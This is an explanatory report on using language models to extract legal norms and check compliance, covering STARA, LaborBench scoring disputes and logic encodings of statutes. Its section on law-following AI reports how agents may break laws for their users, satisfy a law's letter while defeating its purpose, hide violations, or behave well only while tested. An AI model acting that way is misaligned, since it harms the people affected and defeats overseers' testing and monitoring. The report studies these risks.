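# Using language models to extract and verify legal and ethical norms for compliance

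## Norms, extraction and compliance checking: the basic ideas

A norm is a rule that says what someone must, must not or may do, together with its conditions and exceptions. Statutes, regulations, contracts and professional codes of ethics contain many norms, but people can seldom apply them without some work. A provision, meaning a numbered piece of a legal text such as an article or section, may contain several norms, and one norm may span several provisions. Norm extraction means stating the norms in a source explicitly. Compliance checking means deciding whether a past or planned action conforms to them. Lawyers and compliance officers have always done both. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now do part of this work because they accept ordinary legal prose as input.

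### The parts of a norm

The following rule is invented, but it resembles many real ones: "A company that loses customers' personal data must tell them within 30 days, unless the data were encrypted." Taken apart, the data-loss rule looks like this:

| Part of the norm | In the data-loss rule |
|---|---|
| Who has the duty | A company |
| Type of norm | Obligation ("must") |
| Action | Telling the customers |
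| Condition | The company has lost customers' personal data |
| Exception | The data were encrypted |
| Deadline | 30 days |

The norm would be a prohibition if it used "must not" instead of "must", and a permission if it used "may". Permissions matter to compliance because they can limit obligations found elsewhere. For example, a provision allowing companies to withhold news of a loss while the police investigate would change what the data-loss rule requires in practice.

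Researchers have drawn up several schemes for recording these parts. *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (2026) describes two of them, FLINT and LegalRuleML. FLINT models legal relations through actors, actions, preconditions and effects. LegalRuleML is a file format that marks obligations and permissions, handles time and links each rule to the provision it came from. Much of a law consists of definitions, which also need recording. The data-loss rule, for example, is of little use until someone defines "personal data". *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts 619 definitional rules in DAPRECO, a collection of data-protection rules written in logic, compared with 271 obligations and 76 permissions.

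The table doesn't include a start date for the 30 days because the rule doesn't specify one. The period could start on the day of the loss or the day the company noticed it. Gaps like this are common, and whoever extracts the norm has to fill or flag them.

### From source to verdict

Suppose an employee of a hotel chain leaves a laptop on a train on 1 March. The laptop holds unencrypted guest names and passport numbers. The chain notices the loss on 20 March and writes to the guests on 9 April. Working out from the law whether the chain complied takes five steps.

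The first task is to find the provisions that apply. The input is a body of law and a description of the situation, and the output is a list of provisions. In this example, the list would include the data-loss rule, the definition of personal data, and perhaps the law of other countries where guests live.

Extraction turns those provisions into explicit norms, written either in structured English or as formalizations. A formalization is an extracted norm written in logic or code so that a program can apply it.

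A person or system must then check the extracted norms for faithfulness, which is how closely what a norm requires and permits matches its source. The checker accepts, corrects or discards each norm. For example, if the source says only "within 30 days" and the extraction reads "within 30 days of noticing the loss", a careful checker would point out the addition.

Establishing the facts is a separate task that relies on travel records, the laptop's settings and the letters to guests. It answers each factual question needed to apply the norm, such as whether the data were encrypted and on what date the chain wrote to them.

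The last step, application, combines norms and facts into a verdict. The chain broke the rule if the deadline ran from the loss and fell on 31 March, but complied if it ran from the day the chain noticed the loss and fell on 19 April. The facts and arithmetic are the same in both cases, so the verdicts differ only because of four words introduced at the extraction step.

A wrong verdict is a false clearance if the action actually breaks a norm, and a false alarm if it actually complies. For example, omitting the deadline from an extracted norm will lead to a false clearance for a company that waits a year, while omitting the encryption exception will lead to a false alarm for every encrypted laptop.

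One can skip most of this process by giving a language model the law and an account of the facts and asking for a verdict. The verdict may well be right, but it comes without a stated norm that anyone can inspect. When it is wrong, it is hard to tell whether the model missed a provision, misread it or confused the facts.

### Open texture

Some cases would stay hard even with perfect extraction. Suppose that a conductor finds the laptop after an hour and hands it back, with no sign that anyone opened it. The guests' data were out of the chain's control for that hour, but the rule does not settle whether the chain "lost" them, however closely one reads it. A court or regulator would have to decide, probably by asking what the rule is for and how earlier cases were decided. Legal and moral words have open texture, meaning that the text alone leaves some cases undecided. "Reasonable" and "fair"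 have far more of it than "30 days" does.

When a norm contains a vague word, a system can pick an answer, decline to give one, or return an answer with a condition attached. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes the conditional approach for a statute that made some routes to citizenship depend on "good character" without defining it. The simplest treatment was to assume that the vague requirement holds and state that assumption in the result: Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character. This is honest, but it leaves the user to decide whether he is, and a law with a dozen such words would produce an answer with a dozen conditions. The paper also discusses rules of thumb drawn from past cases, which would settle more cases but not all of them.

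### Measuring and checking

Researchers usually measure how well a system extracts norms by comparing its output with reference answers prepared by people. Suppose lawyers list ten norms in a regulation and a system lists eight, six of which match the lawyers' list. Precision is the share of the system's findings that are right, here 6 out of 8, or 75 percent. Recall is the share of the right answers that the system finds, here 6 out of 10, or 60 percent. A missed obligation tends to lead to a false clearance, because nobody checks an action against a norm that is not on the list, while an invented obligation leads to false alarms.

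Reference answers can themselves be wrong. If the lawyers overlooked the encryption exception, a model that included it would lose marks for being right.

Because lawyers' time is expensive, some studies instead use an LLM judge, a language model that scores or approves a model's output. A researcher might give the judge the data-loss rule and the extraction "a company must report any loss of customer data within 30 days" and ask whether the two match. They do not, because the extraction omits the exception and does not say that the customers must be told. Researchers have to test whether the judge detects such errors. If the judge and the extracting model tend to misread the same phrases, the judge's approval is weak evidence that an extraction is correct.

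A solver, such as Z3, is a program that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. One could give it the formalized data-loss rule with the days counted from the loss, the facts about the hotel chain, and the statement that the chain complied. The solver would report a contradiction, which means that the chain did not comply. Unlike a language model's opinion, this result follows strictly from the statements supplied, but it is only as reliable as those statements. If the formalization left out the encryption exception, the solver would always report that a company with encrypted laptops had not complied, and its output would not reveal the error.

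### Law written as code

Researchers were putting law into a form that machines can apply long before language models existed. Sergot, Sadri and their co-authors translated most of the British Nationality Act 1981 into Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of if-then rules. Under the act's first clause, a person born in the United Kingdom after the act took effect is a citizen if, at the time of birth, their father or mother was a citizen or was settled there. In Prolog this became a rule with a conclusion (the person acquires citizenship on a certain date under section 1.1) and a list of conditions (place of birth, date of birth, a parent who qualifies). The program worked backwards from a question to the conditions, prompted the user for any missing facts, and could print the chain of rules that led to its answer.

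To handle exceptions, Sergot and colleagues mostly used the convention that an exception does not apply unless the program can show that it does. In the data-loss rule, this would mean treating the data as unencrypted until someone produces evidence of encryption. This is often sensible, but it also decides who has to prove what, which the sentence in the statute may not specify.

In 1983 Sadri, then a student, encoded about 50 of the act's 73 pages in two months without expert legal help, and the group put the complete act at about 500 rules. They had chosen a favourable statute, fairly self-contained and at that time free of case law, but later provisions still kept forcing them to change rules they had already written. For example, the act treats a man as the father only of his legitimate children, and another section lets a child become legitimate when the parents marry. "Parent" therefore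 had to become a relation that holds on a particular date, and every rule that mentioned parents had to change. With hundreds of rules in place, they wrote, whether a change was easy or meant a major restructuring was "largely a matter of luck".

Governments took up the practice in earnest about three decades later, often under the name Rules as Code. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) traces it to New Zealand's Better Rules programme of 2018. In the same year, Denmark began to insist that new laws be "digital-ready". French finance officials have since written parts of their country's tax law in a programming language called Catala. In New South Wales, Australia, one department translated a 2020 regulation on community gaming into code, and another agency used that code to build a compliance tool.

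The obstacle has always been the labour of translating law into code. Writing law directly as code is rigorous, but *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* notes that few people are fluent in both law and logic. Earlier attempts to automate the translation made little progress. *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* cites work on the tax code in which the text was too complex for the language-processing tools of the time.

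Language models revived the idea because they can write the first draft. *Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to translate the data-breach notification laws of 13 US states, which are real laws similar to the data-loss rule, into Python code. Nearly all of the code compiled, and precision and recall were strong for most of the attributes scored. The second result is stronger evidence, because code can run without errors and still misstate the law. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) called manual translation of statutes "a constraining assumption" of its best-performing method, but suggested that much of the encoding could become semi-automatic, because OpenAI's o3 model had relative success translating some of the rules itself. More recent work, such as *Law And Order* (2026), uses models to turn tax instructions into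 working programs.

Few people building these systems propose leaving out human review. *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026) reports that open-textured language, cross-references and exceptions make law hard to formalize, and has experts validate the rules that a model drafts. The Wolfram Language paper similarly recommends that models translate, formal systems verify and people adjudicate.

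### Law-following AI and legal alignment

The same steps matter to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems follow constraints that people set. Companies increasingly use AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer as well as answering questions, and an agent can commit fraud or break into a network much as a person can. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that in high-stakes settings, above all in government, developers should design agents to refuse illegal actions even when the user orders them. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their users and break the law whenever that benefits them. The proposal covers only some laws, chiefly criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law (the law of civil wrongs).

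Earlier scholars had mostly imagined hard-coding a few fixed legal rules into a machine. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, since models can read statutes as written. Their approach depends on models reading the law well, because an agent has to work out whether the law obliges it to refuse a command, and would be much less useful if it had to consult a human lawyer every time. The evidence they had was mixed. On LegalBench, a 2023 test of legal reasoning, GPT-4 applied rules to facts correctly 82.2 percent of the time, but models recalled the right rule in only 59.2 percent of cases. Newer models have long since overtaken the ones tested, but the gap between the two scores is still a reason to treat finding the law and applying it as separate steps.

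Open texture is a more serious problem for an agent, because the agent has to act on its reading of a rule. If it relies on its own judgment, it may reach radically unorthodox conclusions and act on them. O'Keefe et al. find it more appealing for the agent to predict how a court would decide, but courts hardly ever consider some of the rules that bind governments. An agent that predicts rulings also should not count an action as lawful because it could hide the evidence or bribe the judge.

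Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, propose a wider programme that would use the content of law as a target for AI behaviour, the methods of legal interpretation as a guide for reasoning about unclear instructions, and legal structures, such as the duties an agent owes to the person it acts for, as a model for building trustworthy systems. Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, expresses the last two ideas by saying that law can be a coach for AI as well as an umpire. Law is attractive because it has more legitimacy than a company's own list of values, at least in a democracy, where it is made through a public process. Kolt and colleagues still regard it as a minimum standard, since plenty of harmful conduct is legal. They also say that AI systems must be able to understand the law and reason about it in order to uphold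 it.

The main objection to both proposals is that a system that can state the law perfectly may still not follow it. Researchers have already recorded agents doing things that would be illegal for a person. The proponents concede much of this. O'Keefe and his co-authors write that agents will not follow the law by default, because current training methods don't strongly assure that an agent will obey any particular constraint, and because an agent that faithfully serves a criminal will help with crimes. Kolt and his co-authors add that a system might keep to the letter of a law while defeating its purpose, or that developers trying to score well on a compliance test might produce a system whose violations are merely harder to detect.

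They respond by demanding evidence of behaviour. O'Keefe and his co-authors would require anyone who wants to deploy an agent in a high-stakes setting to show beforehand that it follows the law. Kolt and his co-authors call for tests of what agents do, rather than what they know about law, with independent testers, deliberate attempts to provoke violations, and monitoring after release. This reasonably answers the objection that legal knowledge proves nothing about conduct, though it cannot rule out an agent that behaves well only while being tested. It also makes norm extraction more important, because a tester must establish what the law required in each test case before scoring the agent's conduct. If the tester leaves that to a language model, perhaps even the one under test, an error in the extracted norm becomes an error in the evidence that the agent is safe to deploy.

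## Finding every provision that applies

A compliance check can use only the provisions that someone has found. Suppose the encryption exception to the data-loss rule is in a separate section forty pages later. If a system found that section but misread it, a reviewer could compare the extracted norm with the cited text and correct the mistake. If the system missed the section, the reviewer would have no citation to check, and the extracted norm would look complete. To confirm that nothing was missing, the reviewer would have to search the whole code, which is the work the system was supposed to save.

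Governments have trouble finding every relevant provision in their own laws. Surani, Gailmard and colleagues report in *What Is the Law?* that US Justice Department lawyers began counting federal crimes in 1982 and after two years had only a rough estimate of 3,000. San Francisco had no complete list of its own commissions, and estimates ranged from 115 to 135.

AI searches are already used in drafting legislation. San Francisco's city attorney's office worked with a Stanford lab to look for redundancies in the city code, and in July 2026 the Board of Supervisors passed the resulting 362-page ordinance by seven votes to four. According to Mission Local (2026), critics thought the ordinance was too broad for a single vote and worried about changes to reporting requirements, including some on surveillance.

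### What makes a legal code hard to search

The US Code has about 33 million words, and *AI for Statutory Simplification* (Hariri and Ho, 2025) collected state statutes totaling 488 million words in 1.8 million sections. Computers cope well with that much text, so the difficulty of finding every provision that applies comes more from how the codes are arranged.

Definitions are often far from the rules that use them. One section of San Francisco's Administrative Code defines terms for all of Chapter 41, so someone who reads only another section of that chapter may misunderstand a word. The same word can also mean different things in different codes. US states decide whether an unemployed worker qualifies for benefits based on wages in a "base period", usually the first four of the last five completed calendar quarters. An alternative base period counts more recent quarters for workers who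 would otherwise not qualify, while an extended base period counts earlier quarters for people who were ill or injured. The U.S. Department of Labor warns that some state laws use the word "alternative" for extended base periods. Searching for that word will therefore return some of the wrong provisions.

Many provisions are fragments of sentences. One paragraph of the US Code refers only to efficiencies, cost savings or added costs from transferring agencies to "the Corporation". A reader needs the opening words of the list it belongs to to learn that this is an item in a plan the president must send to Congress, and a definition elsewhere to learn which corporation it is.

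One subsection can change the effect of another through exceptions and cross-references. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Utah, where the state may not recover its attorney's fees if an official's error caused an overpayment of benefits. An earlier subsection still requires the person to repay the money regardless of fault, but someone who read only the rule on fees could think the debt was forgiven.

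Codes also keep text that no longer applies. Section 1423 of Vermont's statutes contains two wage tests for extended benefits, one for benefit years that began between January 1988 and March 1993 and another for all later years. A search can still return the older test, and only the dates show that it has lapsed.

### How STARA searches a code

Surani and colleagues built the Statutory Research Assistant (STARA) at Stanford to produce statutory surveys, which list every provision on a topic. The system is in closed beta. Stanford RegLab's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists the US Code, federal regulations and the codes of all 50 states among the texts STARA covers.

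STARA first splits a code into its smallest numbered units and records each unit's position in the hierarchy. It then regroups the units into pieces of roughly 1,000 words, because the team found that models often lacked context with fewer than 100 words and became unreliable with more than 2,000. Official files mark the structure of the US Code. For other codes, the software has to infer the structure from numbering and similar patterns. A wrong inference could place a clause under the wrong parent, and every later step would then misread it.

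Next, STARA gives each piece the context a reader would need: the headings above it, the definitions that apply to its terms, the opening words of any sentence that the numbering has broken up, and later text that modifies it. For the paragraph about cost savings, this context includes the president's duty and the identity of the Corporation. Because the method depends on visible structure, it could fail to attach an exception in a distant chapter if nothing in the rule refers to it.

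Surani and colleagues tested how much the context helped by running the search for federal crimes with parts of the system removed. With plain text and basic instructions, 58 percent of the provisions returned actually defined crimes, compared with 98 percent for the full system. Recall was about 99 percent in both cases. The context mainly improved how well STARA interpreted the provisions. The share of sampled provisions for which it correctly stated the offence, its severity and the penalty rose from 28 to 76 percent. The team points out that provisions about crimes are fairly easy to spot, so context may matter more for finding provisions on other subjects.

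The user then describes what counts as relevant, and a language model expands the description into detailed criteria. A gap in the description affects the results. For example, if the user does not say whether expired rules count, the model may include some and leave out others.

An optional keyword filter reduces the cost by sending the model only provisions that match certain text patterns, such as "nonprofit" or "religious". This step is the most likely to lose a provision permanently, because the model never sees text that expresses the same idea in other words. Users can switch the filter off and pay for the model to read everything. The team also tried searching by similarity of meaning, but this missed many of the less typical provisions.

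Finally, a language model (Meta's Llama 3.3 in the published version) compares each remaining piece with the criteria, accepts or rejects it, and generates an explanation. The model can misclassify a provision, and because it checks the pieces one at a time, it could also reject two provisions that create a duty only in combination.

In its first tests, STARA found 99.8 percent of the 1,469 federal criminal provisions on an existing list, plus 514 that were not on it. The recall figure may overstate how thorough STARA is, because researchers had compiled the list by searching for typical phrases such as "shall be fined or imprisoned". Both the list and STARA could miss a crime with unusual wording, and the score would not drop. Surani and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that keyword filters may cause STARA to miss some of the same provisions that human researchers miss.

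### The LaborBench test

The LaborBench test is based on lawyers' work rather than a phrase search. Lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend about six months a year comparing the states' unemployment insurance laws and publish the results as roughly 200 pages of tables. Hariri and Ho turned the 2023 edition into questions with reference answers. One question is whether a state allows people to have state income tax withheld from their benefits.

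Afane and colleagues tested STARA and two commercial survey tools, Westlaw AI and Lexis+ AI, on 1,647 yes-or-no questions of 40 types. The makers of the two commercial tools advertise surveys of all 50 states within minutes. For comparison, Afane and colleagues took results from Hariri and Ho for ordinary retrieval, in which a program fetches the passages most similar to the question and a language model answers from them. In the table, accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly, while precision and recall concern the "yes" answers. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum.

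| System | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% | 0.81 |
| Ordinary retrieval | 66% | 57% | 81% | 0.67 |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% | 0.41 |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% | 0.64 |

The commercial tools failed in opposite ways. Westlaw AI answered "yes" far too often, giving 596 wrong "yes" answers, compared with 181 for STARA and 97 for Lexis+ AI. Its high recall is therefore little evidence that it can find law. A list of federal crimes cannot be produced by answering "yes", and when Surani and colleagues asked Westlaw's survey tool for one, it found 7.2 percent of the known provisions and cited 121 that do not exist. Lexis+ AI missed most of the provisions it should have found, and its answers depended on how many states the user asked about. On 24 questions about excluded jobs, half its answers changed when the researchers asked about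 three states at a time instead of all 50, and accuracy rose from 66 to 83 percent.

Westlaw AI was also at a disadvantage because it accepts only 300 characters per query, so the researchers had to cut the explanations they gave the other systems. For a question about farm workers, the explanation ran to more than 1,500 characters. The researchers write that the questions themselves were identical, but in one of their two printed examples, the other systems' question is about drug and alcohol provisions and Westlaw AI's is about gross misconduct. This may be an error in preparing the paper, but it leaves some doubt about the comparison.

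Afane and colleagues give inconsistent figures for a program that answers "yes" to everything. Its F1 is 73 percent in the text but 0.67 in the table, which also lists an accuracy of 0.50. Neither set of figures fits the test. Accuracy, precision and recall together determine the share of reference answers that are "yes", and all four rows above imply about 42 percent. Always answering "yes" would therefore give 42 percent accuracy and an F1 of about 0.59. Always answering "no" would give 58 percent accuracy, the same as Westlaw AI. The paper describes both commercial tools as below the baseline on F1, but with the recalculated F1 this is true only of Lexis+ AI.

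The paper's abstract lists the accuracy of ordinary retrieval as 70 percent, but its table lists 66 percent and labels that row as the best model Hariri and Ho tested. The 66 percent is actually their average across all combinations of search method and model. Their most accurate combination, which used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, reached 72 percent, so STARA's lead over the best ordinary system is about 11 points rather than 17. Hariri and Ho also used models from 2024, mostly small and cheap ones, so their figures do not show what ordinary retrieval can do with current models.

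### Retrieval errors and reasoning errors

A system makes a retrieval error when the relevant provision never reaches the model that answers the question. Federal law requires unemployment coverage for workers at a religious, charitable or educational nonprofit only if the organization employs at least four people for twenty weeks in a year. Some states cover smaller organizations, but the wording of their provisions varies widely. STARA's keyword filter discarded some of these provisions because they did not match its patterns, and the system answered "no" for those states.

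In a reasoning error, the model has the text and draws the wrong conclusion. One question asked whether a state may deduct food-stamp debts from unemployment benefits. For Michigan, STARA found a section that lets the state share information with the federal department that runs the food-stamp programme, and treated it as permission to deduct the money. The citation was real, but anyone who opened the section could see that it did not authorize deductions.

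The two problems need different fixes. A wider search would have helped with the nonprofits, but in Michigan it would only have given the model more text to misread. Hariri and Ho checked 30 answers from ordinary retrieval by hand and found that the right section was among the five retrieved in 93 percent of cases. Even when the model cited the correct section, it answered correctly only 79 percent of the time, so reading the law was a bigger obstacle for those 2024 models than finding it.

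STARA missed 69 provisions, 24 of them on just two questions, the one about nonprofits and one about whether claimants may look only for part-time work. Keyword filters explain some of these misses. But in Utah, Oregon and Nevada, the rules on part-time work are in regulations or agency policy, and STARA searched only statutes, so even a better search of the statutes would not have found them. These omissions are just as serious in a real compliance check, because regulations are binding too.

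### The correction from 83 to 92 percent

Afane and colleagues checked STARA's 181 apparently wrong "yes" answers against the state codes and concluded that 135 were right and that the Labor Department's lawyers had missed the provisions. Of the rest, 44 were reasoning errors and two cited the wrong state's law. Counting the 135 as correct raises accuracy to 92 percent, precision to 94 percent and recall to 89 percent.

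Some of the gaps are clear. California's code allows the state to waive repayment of benefits when recovery would be "against equity and good conscience", or when the employer induced the overpayment, but the U.S. Department of Labor's tables listed only a waiver for financial hardship. Waivers of this kind account for the largest share of the 135 cases. The department describes the tables as reference material, not an official interpretation of state law, and invites corrections.

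Hariri and Ho's test design probably added to the count. Some of the department's tables list only the states with an unusual rule, and Hariri and Ho used "no" as the answer for any state missing from such a table. Some of these answers therefore show only that the lawyers did not list the state, not that its code contains no such provision.

At least one correction is doubtful. Missouri was the only omission that the team confirmed on the question about alternative base periods, but the state's alternative base period appears never to have taken effect. Section 288.501 of Missouri's code describes one, but says that the section "shall not take effect" unless the US Secretary of Labor certifies it. An official note in Justia's *2020 Missouri Revised Statutes* (2020) records that this had not happened by 2016. The National Employment Law Project (2015) explains that an expiry clause in the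 law prevented certification, and the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Modernization Incentive Payment State Certifications* does not list Missouri among the certified states. The condition was still in the code in January 2025, according to FindLaw's *Extension of benefits*.

The department's lawyers may well have left Missouri out on purpose. The same act, the Missouri House of Representatives' *House Bill No. 1075*, also rewrote the state's section on extended benefits. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Comparison of State Unemployment Insurance Laws 2009* (2009), in an update covering new laws from the first half of 2009, includes Missouri in its table on extended benefits but not in its table of alternative base periods. This suggests the lawyers had read the act and knew that part of it was dormant.

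Afane and colleagues noticed that the Missouri section was conditional but still counted it as an omission by the department. Elsewhere they marked STARA wrong for reporting a Michigan benefit formula that applied only to benefit years before October 2000. Neither provision was in force, so it is hard to see why reporting one should be right and reporting the other wrong. They note that the questions never specified whether expired provisions should count, which partly explains the problem. One doubtful case hardly changes the total, but it shows that "missed by the lawyers" can reflect a disagreement about what the question meant.

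The choice of answers to recheck also favours STARA. The team reviewed STARA's disagreements with the reference answers but did not systematically review cases where both had found nothing. This can lead to answers first scored as errors being rescored as correct, but it cannot reveal mistakes that STARA shares with the reference answers. STARA and the department agreed on roughly 1,400 questions. If both were wrong on 3 percent of those, STARA's accuracy would fall by about 2.5 points, to just under 90 percent.

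The researchers also did not rescore the other systems. In a check of three question types, 7 of STARA's 9 apparently wrong "yes" answers proved correct, compared with 3 of 8 for Lexis+ AI and 5 of 47 for Westlaw AI. This supports the view that Westlaw AI's errors were mostly real, but three question types are too few to represent all 40. The fair comparison is still 83 percent against 64 and 58, since all three figures come from the same uncorrected answers.

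Some of the people who judged the disputed answers had a stake in the result. Afane and colleagues state that test authors had helped develop STARA, and Daniel Ho co-wrote the STARA paper, the LaborBench paper and the 2026 test. The 2026 paper reports no independent second review of the 135 corrections, but it gives statutory citations for many of its decisions, so outsiders can check cases like Missouri. STARA's lead over the commercial tools is too large for these doubts to reverse, but 92 percent probably overstates its accuracy.

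### Scoring a system against human answers

When the lawyers' reference answers are incomplete, measured precision is too low, especially for a thorough system, because correct findings that the lawyers missed count as errors. STARA's precision rose from 76 to 94 percent once the researchers allowed for these omissions. Measured recall can be too high, because it leaves out provisions that both the lawyers and the system missed. This risk is greatest when the lawyers and the system search in similar ways, as with the list of federal crimes.

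The same applies to any system that extracts norms. If a model lists an obligation that the lawyers did not, someone has to check the source before concluding that the model made it up. The reviewers should do this for every system in the comparison, without knowing which system produced each answer, and should include a sample of the answers everyone agreed on. They also need to decide beforehand what counts as a correct answer. Afane and colleagues recommend specifying the date at which the law applies, how to treat expired provisions and exceptions, and whether regulations count as well as statutes.

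Even a careful sample gives only a loose limit on how many relevant provisions a search has missed. Suppose a system rejects 10,000 provisions, and a lawyer reads 100 of them at random and finds none relevant. The lawyer can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 3 percent of the rejected provisions are relevant, but that could still be nearly 300 provisions. A second search by a different method, such as one without keyword filters, can reduce the uncertainty by finding candidates for the lawyer to read.

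## Turning legal text into structured rules

After a search finds the relevant provisions, someone has to state their norms precisely enough to apply. Researchers use several formats, from simple tables to formal logic, and each shows some parts of a norm and hides others.

### The data-loss rule in two simple formats

The simplest format is a table of fields. Dal Pont, Galli and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in EU Regulation?*, used a more detailed set of fields than the table at the start of this report. Applied to the data-loss rule, it gives:

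| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Type | Obligation to act |
| Addressee (who has the duty) | A company |
| Predicate (the required action) | Must tell |
| Target (what the action concerns) | The loss of the data (not stated) |
| Beneficiary | The customers |
| Specifications (standard, method or time) | Within 30 days |
| Pre-conditions | The company lost customers' personal data; the data were not encrypted |

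The rule doesn't specify what the company must tell its customers, so whoever fills in the table has to infer the target. The table represents the encryption exception as a condition that must be absent. It doesn't show whether both pre-conditions must hold or one is enough, and Dal Pont and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme leaves out connectors such as "and" and "or".

A tree makes those connections visible:

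```
A company must tell its customers within 30 days
  IF it lost the customers' personal data
  UNLESS the data were encrypted
```

With more conditions, each branch would show whether all of them must hold or only one. PROLEG, a version of Prolog designed for legal reasoning, displays its results as a tree of this kind. Solid arrows connect a conclusion to its conditions, dotted arrows connect it to its exceptions, and each box shows whether that step succeeded or failed. *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* gives the example of a bank that wants to keep using a person's data after the person has withdrawn consent. The tree ends in a failure mark, which a lawyer can trace back to the withdrawal.

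### Defeasible deontic logic

A third format is defeasible deontic logic. "Deontic" means concerned with duties and permissions, and "defeasible" means that a stronger rule can defeat a weaker one. *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025) uses this logic to encode Australian telecommunications rules.

The building blocks are atoms, short statements that are either true or false in a given case. In the atom encrypted(X), X stands for the case, and a minus sign in front of an atom means "not". Three operators express what the law requires: [O] for obligation, [F] for prohibition and [P] for permission. Each rule has a name, a list of premises and one conclusion. The data-loss rule needs two rules and a priority:

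```
r1: company(X), lostCustomerData(X) => [O] tellWithin30Days(X)
r2: encrypted(X) => [P] -tellWithin30Days(X)
r2 > r1
```

The first rule creates the duty to tell customers. The second permits a company not to tell them if the data were encrypted, and the last line gives r2 priority when the two conflict.

Here, unlike in ordinary logic, new information can remove a conclusion that already follows. To prove a conclusion, a program must find a rule that supports it and whose premises are all true. It must then check that every rule for the opposite conclusion either has unmet premises or is defeated by an applicable rule with higher priority. For the hotel chain's unencrypted laptop, r1 applies and r2 does not, so the duty holds. If the laptop had been encrypted, r2 would apply and take priority, so the duty would no longer hold.

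If someone forgot the last line, the two rules would block each other and the program could prove neither the duty nor the permission. A person looking only for broken duties might not notice, because no duty would appear and encrypted laptops would correctly raise no alarm. The omission becomes dangerous when an exception has its own exception. Suppose a later section requires companies to tell customers even about encrypted data if the key was lost too:

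```
r3: lostCustomerData(X), encrypted(X), lostKey(X) => [O] tellWithin30Days(X)
r3 > r2
```

The priority restores the duty for a company that lost both the laptop and the key. Without it, r2 would still block the duty, and the company would be wrongly cleared.

The new section required no change to r1 or r2, unlike the later provisions that disrupted the British Nationality Act program. But priorities don't help when a later provision changes what a word means, as happened there with "parent". The program also treats the names of atoms as arbitrary labels. The atom tellWithin30Days(X) doesn't specify when the 30 days begin, so the person who supplies the facts has to decide.

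### From telecommunications rules to logic

Writing such rules by hand is slow. Horner and colleagues cite informal estimates that an experienced coder manages four or five pages of law a day. They tested whether language models could write the rules for the complaint-handling sections of Australia's Telecommunications Consumer Protections Code.

The team first had DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, split the text into small units. Some articles run to four or five pages, and models tend to lose details in passages that long. But when the units are very short, the model is less likely to use the same atom names throughout. As a compromise, the team split only lists with more than two items.

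Next, the researchers gave a model one unit at a time, with three worked examples and instructions to define the atoms, work out the if-then structure, identify the duties and permissions, and write the rules. They tried eight OpenAI and DeepSeek models from 2024 and 2025.

Finally, they checked form and meaning with six questions. The first was whether the rules covered everything in the unit. The other five were whether each rule was well formed, matched the meaning of the text, had the right operator, had the right conditions, and had clear and consistent names for its atoms. A rule that failed one of these five automatically failed the ones after it. A unit's score was the average share of the five questions that its rules passed, cut in half if anything was missing. If a model extracted r1 perfectly but left out the encryption exception, the unit would score 0.5. A stricter version gave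 credit only for perfect units.

Horner and colleagues also compared the output with 52 reference rules written by experts. The table gives some of the results. Precision and recall here count only rules whose conditions and conclusion both matched a reference rule in meaning.

| Method | Model | Rules produced | Conclusion matched | Conditions matched too | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
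| One unit at a time | o3 | 57 | 44 | 36 | 63% | 69% |
| One unit at a time | GPT-4o | 47 | 42 | 32 | 68% | 62% |
| All units together | o4-mini | 47 | 41 | 36 | 77% | 69% |
| All units together | GPT-4o | 36 | 30 | 29 | 81% | 56% |
| Extra training on 44 other units | GPT-4o | 45 | 41 | 36 | 80% | 69% |
| One model for atoms, another for rules | DeepSeek-R1, then GPT-4o | 44 | 36 | 29 | 66% | 56% |

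No method recovered more than 36 of the 52 rules. The models always chose the right operator, and most of their conclusions matched, but they had more trouble with conditions. GPT-4o, working one unit at a time, found the right conclusion for 42 rules but the right conditions for only 32 of them. Such a model would reliably report that a company must notify its customers, but would be less reliable in reporting when it must do so.

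Giving GPT-4o all the units together raised precision but lowered recall, because the model tended to merge facts that needed separate rules. Extra training improved results after one pass through the examples, but further passes made them worse. Splitting the work between two models did worse than the best single prompt. Changing the second model made little difference, so the researchers attributed the weaker results to the first stage, where a model picks the atoms.

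Some of the models' apparent errors came from gaps in the reference rules. One clause requires a supplier to explain its priorities to consumers who are unhappy with the time limits or who ask for urgent treatment. The reference rules cover only the unhappy consumers, so models that also covered the urgent requests lost precision. An older program with hand-written parsing rules had a reported precision of 59 percent and recall of 67 percent on the same sections, but its developers counted 36 reference rules where Horner and colleagues counted 52, so it is unclear whether the program or the language models did better.

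Even experts often turn the same legal text into different rules. Horner and colleagues cite an experiment in which three experienced coders separately encoded parts of the Australian Copyright Act. Only about 3 percent of their rules matched in meaning. After the coders agreed on a common vocabulary, the figure rose to between 26 and 53 percent. A model's rule can therefore differ from the reference encoding and still be a defensible reading of the law.

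A more serious problem is that rules that look correct individually may not work together. The experts always wrote resolvable15Days(X), but the models wrote resolveIn15Days(X) in one place and resolvedBy15Days(X) in another, and a program treats the models' two versions as unrelated facts. One clause allows a supplier to close a complaint if it has complied with certain other clauses. The models created atoms for that compliance, but none of the rules for the other clauses used them, so the permission could never take effect. When the researchers supplied a list of earlier atoms, the models reused more of them, but often in the wrong places.

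The researchers also left out priorities between rules because the text contained few of them. Their results therefore provide little evidence of how well models handle the part of the logic designed for exceptions.

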